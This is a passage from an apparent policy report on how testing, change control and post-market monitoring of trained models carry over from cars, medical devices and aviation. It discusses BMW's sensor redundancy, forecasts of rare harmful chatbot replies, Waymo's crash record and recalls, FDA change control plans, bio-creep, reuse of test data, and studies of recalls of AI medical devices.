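Carmakers can also reduce the testing they need by designing a system whose parts back one another up. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW approached this for its first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Werling and colleagues warn against the "approval trap" of building the complete car first and then trying to measure its failure rate on the road.

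BMW's engineers begin with an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle and a list of hazardous scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate how often it arises, how often each part of the system fails in it, and how severe a collision would be. A simulation combines the estimates into an overall risk, and the engineers check which estimates affect the result most. ISO 21448 recommends breaking a vehicle-level target down into component targets, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. They add that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done it.

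Their example is a car with a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, which brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the chances of a miss as p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person, which has a probability of

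p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 90,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, so testing the sensors separately cuts the data a hundredfold.

Engineers can also work backwards from the car's allowed miss rate to set a test target for each sensor. If the car can miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 and all three sensors are equally good, each sensor can miss about one in 550. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,640 encounters per sensor without a miss, compared with 300,000 for the whole car.

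The hundredfold saving depends on the sensors failing independently, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge. If every miss instead falls among the hardest 1% of pedestrians, as in the earlier example of two networks, the car fails to brake for about one pedestrian in 1,000, and nearly all of the saving disappears. BMW's framework therefore includes a separate analysis of dependence. Butler and Finelli's objection applies too, because they argued that experiments can't establish independence between software versions at extremely low failure rates.

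Testing the whole vehicle works better when a driver is ready to take over. For a lane-keeping system with limited steering force, Werling and colleagues suggest a target of one failure per 1,000 hours. Demonstrating that would take about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, compared with 300 million hours for an ASIL D limit on hardware faults.

### Forecasting rare replies

A chatbot has no separate sensors to test, but its developers can often learn more from a test prompt than whether the reply was acceptable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and developers can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular dangerous reply is, even if the model never gives it during the test.

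Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), used this to predict failures from relatively small tests. They estimated the probability of a bad reply to each prompt and measured how the highest probability grew as they added prompts. The growth followed a regular pattern, which they extended to larger numbers of prompts.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a dangerous reply, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros falls by a third at each step, from nine to six to four. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a chance of about one in 60. All 10,000 prompts would probably pass an ordinary test, so the test would not reveal this higher risk.

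Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This is more informative than the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit. But going from 10,000 prompts to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, well beyond that range. The forecast also relies on later prompts resembling the tested ones, so it doesn't account for an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

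### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reached that total by carrying paying passengers, so most of the evidence came after release.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

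| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The method follows earlier peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

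Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals as error bars, and readers can estimate them from its published figures. Those figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 183, it is roughly 79% to 85%. Both estimates assume that the human benchmark is exact.

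The count of serious crashes could also be too low, because Waymo confirms each one from a police report and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three missing cases would reduce the difference from 95% to 90%. The injury benchmark adjusts for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

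The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old vehicles, so a fairer comparison might be with sober, attentive people driving new cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. For newer cars, it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

The IIHS study is an independent check on Waymo's results. Its researchers examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin their overall crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The injury result is close to Waymo's own, which makes a large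 error in the company's method less likely. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths and uses a national fatality rate that includes freeways. Waymo's record also pools every software release, so it describes the average of many versions rather than the current one. Before a new release goes on the road, Waymo uses a safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether it is safe enough.

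Statistical testing therefore transfers with changes when the harm is common enough to count, as injuries are. The developer has to tie each result to particular places and software versions. Statistical testing alone cannot show that a product is safe from very rare disasters, and this is also true of ordinary software.

### Recalls and investigations

While Waymo was building this record, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, was investigating how Waymo's cars behaved in particular situations. NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations,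 including one in which a student was crossing the street.

Waymo updated the software and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. But on 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A separate investigation concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

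In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could drive into standing water, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 that could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to the recall database entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

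The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company restricted freeway driving elsewhere. At the end of the month it issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. One was for entering closed lanes, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

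Cars with these faults can still have a low crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and its comparison with human drivers would have excluded any on freeways. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't appear in the crash figures. It is also hard to know whether human drivers do better in these situations, because neither Waymo's recall figures nor the school districts' counts include a rate for human drivers. But a regulator doesn't need that rate to act on a fault that keeps recurring near children or road workers, because the fault would show up in injury statistics only after someone was hurt.

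## Can an approval stay valid when the model is retrained?

An approval covers the version of a product that the regulator reviewed, and retraining replaces that version. A maker that often retrains its model must either keep applying for new approvals or persuade the regulator to approve its retraining method in advance. US medical-device law has allowed advance approval since December 2022. This can work if the maker tests and releases the model one version at a time and limits how far the product can drift from the original.

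### How makers control ordinary changes

When a device maker wants to change a product, its staff describe the change, work out which parts and risks it could affect, and decide whether the regulator has to review it. They then repeat the relevant tests, and a named person approves the release and records the reasons.

In the United States, many devices reach the market through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and changes that affect their safety or effectiveness generally need a supplement to that approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes these further applications as the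 general rule. For smaller changes, the maker only has to keep its own records.

The company that sells the head-scan software could therefore move a button on the screen and only need to record the change. If it lowered the alarm threshold, which would catch more bleeds but raise more false alarms, it would probably have to apply again.

With conventional software, engineers can use traceability to find which tests to repeat after a change. Retraining can change any of a model's answers, so they have to repeat all the performance tests, and almost any retraining could require a new application for approval. Leaving the model unchanged is not always safer, because it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change. If each review takes months, doctors may spend those months using a model that the maker already knows how to improve.

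### The three parts of a change plan

FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as a solution in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews them together. The maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025) gives the details. The guidance is not binding, but the exemption from new applications is in the statute.

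The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will carry out the updates.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

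- how the maker will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the people developing the model
- which parts of the model it may retrain, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data
- which measures, statistical tests and pass marks it will use to evaluate the new version
- how it will install the update, inform users, monitor the results and, if necessary, go back to an earlier version

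In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases the software detects) stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. If it fails, the maker must record the failure and keep the old version.

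As an exception to this rule, the maker may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a server lost half the test images, but each repeat gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. A reviewer should look closely at the explanation for any repeat.

A maker that departs from its plan can be breaking the law, and FDA can respond with seizures or injunctions.

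### What a plan can't change

A plan can't change a device's intended use. FDA also expects to reject most changes to the indications for use, which define the disease and the patients, because the safety of such changes would be hard to judge in advance.

FDA's other examples show the limits. The maker of software that analyses skin lesions could extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but would need a new application to use thermal cameras or to sell a version to patients instead of doctors. The maker of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays couldn't extend it to detect collapsed lungs, even if it were equally accurate at both tasks. In the intensive-care example, even if the retrained model could predict instability before it begins, the maker couldn't advertise this ability under the plan, because nobody had agreed on how to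 test it.

Even a change listed in the plan needs a new application if the maker doesn't follow the agreed method. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains its model as planned but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct. It needs a new application because FDA agreed to the plan's pass mark based on the original standard.

The statute also requires a company that uses a rival's device as the comparison for its own 510(k) to use the version that FDA reviewed, not one that the rival has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, small losses of performance in one product could lower the standard for the next.

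### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which is lung scarring with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used that plan to produce version 2.

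Version 1 is a neural network that uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The software combines the results of both networks, or uses version 1 alone if the extra information is missing. This is a bigger change than retraining the same network on more scans, but FDA's guidance allows a plan to include a limited number of new inputs and gives age as an example.

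The study ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Specificity is the share of patients without IPF whom the software identifies as not having it.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Allowed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | 10 |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | 10 |

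This is a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed, and it would also have passed with a margin of 2 points.

The study doesn't establish that version 2 is better, because both intervals include zero. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended, version 2 found only one more of the 40 patients with IPF than version 1 did.

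The 10-point margin is hard to justify. A loss of that size would mean missing about eight more patients, or a quarter of those version 1 found. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which for sensitivity was 31.0%. But that interval is wide because the study was small. With a quarter as many patients, the same method would have allowed a loss of about 18 points, so a company that collected less evidence at the start could release a worse update later. A better margin would depend on how many extra missed cases doctors would accept in return for the benefits of an update.

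The plan also required version 2 to meet the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. For specificity, this was stricter than allowing a 10-point loss, which would have taken it to 76.6%.

Reusing the same patients made the comparison more precise. A patient who is hard to diagnose is hard for both versions, so testing both on the same people removes much of the random variation. With a separate group of 83 IPF patients for each version, the interval for the change in sensitivity would have been about 15 points either side instead of 5. Narrowing it to 5 points would have taken eight or nine times as many patients.

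But the company had already tested version 1 on these patients, so it knew how its first model had performed on them, even though none of them were in the training data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation. The records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how well version 2 works with today's scanners and patients. FDA recommends that plans explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data.

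At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, and the model's full design is proprietary. The reported counts are consistent with one another, so there is no particular reason to doubt them. But the recommendation to make version 2 the primary model comes from a team with ties to the seller, and under the plan the company didn't need FDA to review the results before release. An independent test on new patients would be more informative than another analysis of these 300.

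### How small losses add up

A margin that is harmless once can do damage when a company uses it repeatedly. Suppose that each of five updates lowers Fibresolve's true sensitivity by 3 points, and that each study measures the change exactly, with an interval of 5 points either side. If the company compares each version only with the one before, every interval runs from −8 to +2. That is above −10, so all five updates pass. Sensitivity has fallen to

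41 − (5 × 3) = 26%.

If the company instead compares each version with the original, the second update shows a loss of 6 points. The interval for that loss reaches −11, and the update fails.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last until the newest is much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem with a 5-point margin. The proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by 1.25 points, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

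When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates. The model's sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and its specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When the regulator compared each update with every earlier approved version, sensitivity ended at 77.8% and specificity at 78.1%.

Comparing updates only with the original has a different weakness: a company can lose all the gains it has made since. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Both measures ended at 74.9% under this rule, compared with 79.9% when the regulator compared updates with all earlier versions. FDA's recommendation to compare each update with both the original and the latest version solves much of the problem, but a company could still lose gains it made between those two versions.

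Repeated testing also lets bad updates through by chance. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing, a company that proposes 20 of them can expect to get one approved. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the regulator a limited budget for such errors. Each test uses some of the budget, which is restored after a set period. In one version of the scheme, a clear improvement increases the budget.

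These precautions delay some good updates. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the budget and 77.1% with the simpler comparison against the last version. That loss seems acceptable for preventing a steady decline.

The method is much less reliable when conditions change in ways that affect which version is better. In one such simulation, the strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original model would have given 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same criticism of the earlier methods and looks for rules that allow for such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the whole product every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule. This compromise is sensible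 because the experts can check whether the rule's assumptions still hold.

### Wearing out a test set

Tests also become less informative if a company reuses the same patients too often. Even if developers learn only whether each version passed, they can keep the changes that pass and drop the rest. Eventually, the model may fit the peculiarities of those patients without working better for anyone else.

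*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a paper with four FDA authors, reports a simulation of an extreme case in which the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer trying to exploit the test set proposed 50 changes and tested them all on the same 100 cases. With no correction for reusing the cases, the developer got at least one worse model approved in 75% of the simulations.

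The test results were also misleading. They suggested that the model had become at least 0.02 better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it had actually become 0.025 worse on average. An honest company would do less damage, but it could still overfit by accident.

One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing a 10% risk of error equally among all possible tests, but this would make it almost impossible for any update to pass. The developer's next proposal can depend on every earlier result, so 50 pass-or-fail results create 2⁵⁰ − 1 possible tests, about a million billion. Feng and colleagues found less conservative methods. These methods reuse a successful test's share of the error allowance for later tests and take account of how similar successive models are. In one of them, the developer also states in advance how it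 expects to update the model.

These methods kept the risk of approving a worse model to the intended 10%. A second simulation had a well-meaning developer, 800 test cases and 15 chances to update the model. On average, the obvious remedy approved two updates and the best new method approved 5.5.

Fibresolve's maker has so far tested two versions on data from the same patients. This is unlikely to have made the results much less reliable, unless the company also used the data to choose among several candidates. The risk will grow if it reuses the data to test versions 3, 4 and 5. FDA asks makers that plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

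Even a single update can look better than it is if a company tries several candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this happens across five collections of prediction tasks. Under a rule that accepted any improvement in the score, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on new data. For gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

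Sunaryono's alternative chooses the update with one part of the data and judges it with another. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. Sunaryono both designed and tested the method, and the clinical tests used old records, so it still needs a trial on a product in use. But any maker can easily adopt the practice of choosing and judging updates with separate data.

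### Few plans, and models that learn in use

Most AI devices don't have a change plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan.

The researchers also checked whether public documents described four elements of each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. For 72% of the plans, they found all four. The missing elements may exist in the FDA's confidential files, but doctors and outside researchers can't check them.

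Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Uptake may be low partly because FDA didn't finish its guidance until December 2024. Some makers may also retrain too rarely for a plan to be worth the work, or be unable to predict which changes they will want. The figures don't show whether devices with plans are safer. Finding that out would require evidence from their use, including any recalls.

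A plan can also cover software that updates itself. FDA will consider such plans and suggests that makers set firm limits on what the software may change. But in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they didn't change as they were used. It is unclear whether FDA has since authorised a device that learns in use.

The plan's safeguards depend on having a fixed version to test. Software could automatically collect data for a month, retrain a copy of the model, test the copy on protected data and install it only if it passed. If the model instead adjusted its parameters after every patient, the test results would apply to a version no longer in use. If each hospital's copy learned separately, the maker would need test data and monitoring for each copy.

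Change control can be adapted to models that the maker retrains and releases as fixed versions, because the regulator can approve the retraining method and the pass marks in advance. It fails for a model that keeps changing in use without tests between changes, unless the maker can show that every version the model could reach is safe, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

### Planned changes in European and UN rules

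The EU's AI Act has a similar effect through a different mechanism. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts only if the initial assessment did not foresee it. The provider describes planned changes to the system and its performance in the technical documentation. The exemption for planned changes expressly covers systems that continue to learn after sale.

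The Act leaves more to the provider than FDA does. It has no equivalent of FDA's detailed advice on retraining, repeated tests and comparison with earlier versions. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company that sells hiring software could therefore write a vague plan to "improve accuracy with new data" and then approve it itself. The check is stronger for riskier medical devices, which are assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. Device makers also have to follow EU device law's separate rules on changes to devices.

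A hospital or software firm that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. This rule is harder to apply when a supplier retrains the general-purpose model underlying a product, because the company selling the product may not have planned the change.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates in countries that apply it, and the EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. An approval authority first examines the carmaker's update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The carmaker must identify the software on each vehicle, check that an update is compatible, and assess whether it affects any feature covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the carmaker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. If an installation fails, the vehicle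 must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

These duties transfer to trained models almost unchanged, because an interrupted download is just as dangerous for a neural network's parameters as for ordinary code. The assessment is harder to transfer. An engineer can often show that new code for the radio doesn't affect the brakes, but can't easily show that a pedestrian detector retrained on winter photographs still works as well in summer. The regulation doesn't limit how much performance an update may lose or require a comparison with the original detector. A carmaker could therefore comply with it and install every update safely, yet make the detector slightly worse each time.

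## Does feedback from use find and correct faults in trained models?

Makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft discover some faults only after customers start using the product, so they have to collect reports, look for causes and correct the faults. For trained models, such reports reveal sudden and obvious failures but often don't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. Repairs are also less dependable, because retraining can correct a fault in the cases engineers test but leave it in others.

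### From complaint to recall

Medical-device makers deal with faults through corrective and preventive action (CAPA), in which they find the cause of a fault, remove it and check that the remedy worked. Corrective action stops a fault from happening again, and preventive action stops one that hasn't happened yet but could.

Suppose a hospital complains that the head-scan software failed to flag three bleeds in a week. The company records the complaint and decides whether it has to tell the regulator. US makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Makers normally have 30 days to report, but only five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

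The company's investigators find that the hospital's new scanner stores its images in reverse order, so the software passes them to the model upside down. Engineers correct the software and check whether other scanners could cause the same problem. ISO 13485 then requires the company to make sure that the correction hasn't made the device less safe, and later to review whether it worked. If the hospital still reports missed bleeds three months later, the company starts the investigation again.

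If the same fault appears at other hospitals, the company may have to issue a recall. For software, this often means sending customers an update and a notice, as it did for Waymo's cars, rather than taking the product back. Those cars also show why the last check is necessary, since most of the school-bus incidents behind NHTSA's new inquiry happened after the update.

### What aviation adds

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died.

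The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, partly in response to that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses, including their own. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because it has no power to punish pilots. NASA staff remove identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for an unintentional violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

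Aviation also separates accident investigation from regulation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975. It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Its independence is useful when the regulator may have contributed to the accident. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, which the FAA had accepted.

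The NTSB has shown that this kind of investigation can work for a product with trained components. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. The investigators could trace the failure to brake to how the surrounding software handled uncertain labels, so they didn't have to explain why the labels kept changing.

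Confidential reporting and independent investigation transfer to AI unchanged. An engineer who has skipped a safety test has the same reasons to keep quiet whether the product is an engine or a language model. But investigators can't reproduce what happened without the exact version of the model, its inputs and its logs.

### Two studies of recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database. They found that makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these events.

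Of the recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Allowing for short follow-up, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year and another 3.1% over the next two years. The first year therefore still looks about twice as risky as each of the following two.

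The study's main result was that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study can't establish that the lack of studies caused recalls, because companies decide which devices to test, and the ones they leave untested may differ in other ways. The adjustment also left out an important factor, whether a device contained hardware.

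Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw figures look similar to those of Lee and colleagues:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

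From these counts, the odds of a recall were about 3.2 times as high without a study as with one. The link became much weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Their hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 1.39 for devices with missing information, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The true recall rate for these devices could therefore be from 16% lower than for devices with a study to three and a half times as high.

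Ren and colleagues still counted this as an increased risk, because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. A result can meet that standard and still have a one-in-five chance of being in the wrong direction, and they examined more than 30 variables. The result also concerns devices whose documents left it unclear whether they had a study. Devices that definitely had no study are a better test of the claim, but the paper doesn't list having no study among the characteristics that raise the risk.

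The second study is also not an independent check on the first. Both started from FDA's list of AI devices, so they must have counted many of the same recalls. Ren and colleagues reused data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

Hardware may partly explain the weaker link. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. If makers of combined devices are less likely to publish clinical studies, hardware faults may account for some of the effect that Lee and colleagues attribute to testing. However, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model includes complaints received after sale, and poor testing may lead to recalls through those complaints. By design, their method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no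 effect. The first study is therefore reasonable evidence that untested devices have more recalls, and the second adds little for or against it. Neither shows that testing would have prevented the recalls.

A recall shows that someone found a problem and the maker acted on it, so a company that looks carefully for faults can have more recalls than a careless one. Lee and colleagues also had to exclude software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so a company could fix a serious fault in a routine update without affecting the figures. A device that is useless but harmless may never need a recall. The title of one paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, suggests how little researchers know about whether these products help patients.

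### What event reports miss

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous, because they may have more users or their makers may report more conscientiously. The database has no figures on use from which to calculate a rate.

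All of the reports omit the location of the event, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The categories can also be misleading. Both reports classed as deaths describe patients whose families did not blame the device. One injury report followed a false negative from a heart analysis, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report, a role similar to the NTSB's.

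A more basic problem, which better forms would not solve, is that each report describes one event. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. To find the error, somebody has to compare all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

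The head-scan software can lose accuracy in the same unnoticed way. Suppose 100 hospitals use it and each has 50 patients a year with a bleed. If detection slips from 98% to 96%, the number of missed bleeds doubles from 100 to 200 a year. But the average hospital goes only from one miss to two, and even at 98% the chance of two or more misses in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹) ≈ 0.26.

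A hospital with two misses would have no reason to suspect a change, since that happens about one year in four anyway. The company could easily see the difference if it collected results from every hospital, because it would expect about 100 misses, give or take 20, and would have 200.

Some errors also go unreported. When the software fails to flag a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, and the radiologist who later finds the bleed may never check whether the software should have flagged it. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who find a triage program unhelpful and ignore it, a failure that also produces no report.

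Harm to a group can be just as hard to see from individual cases. If hiring software wrongly rejects a woman, she knows only that she didn't get an interview. She can't compare her treatment with that of thousands of other applicants, so she has no grounds to complain of discrimination. Event reporting alone fails to reveal these three kinds of harm.

### Monitoring without complaints

A maker can look for problems instead of waiting to hear about them, most directly by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. This is practical for head scans because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Each month, the maker could compare the model's flags with the final reports and calculate detection rates by hospital, scanner and patient group. It would need the hospitals' agreement and a lawful way to use the data.

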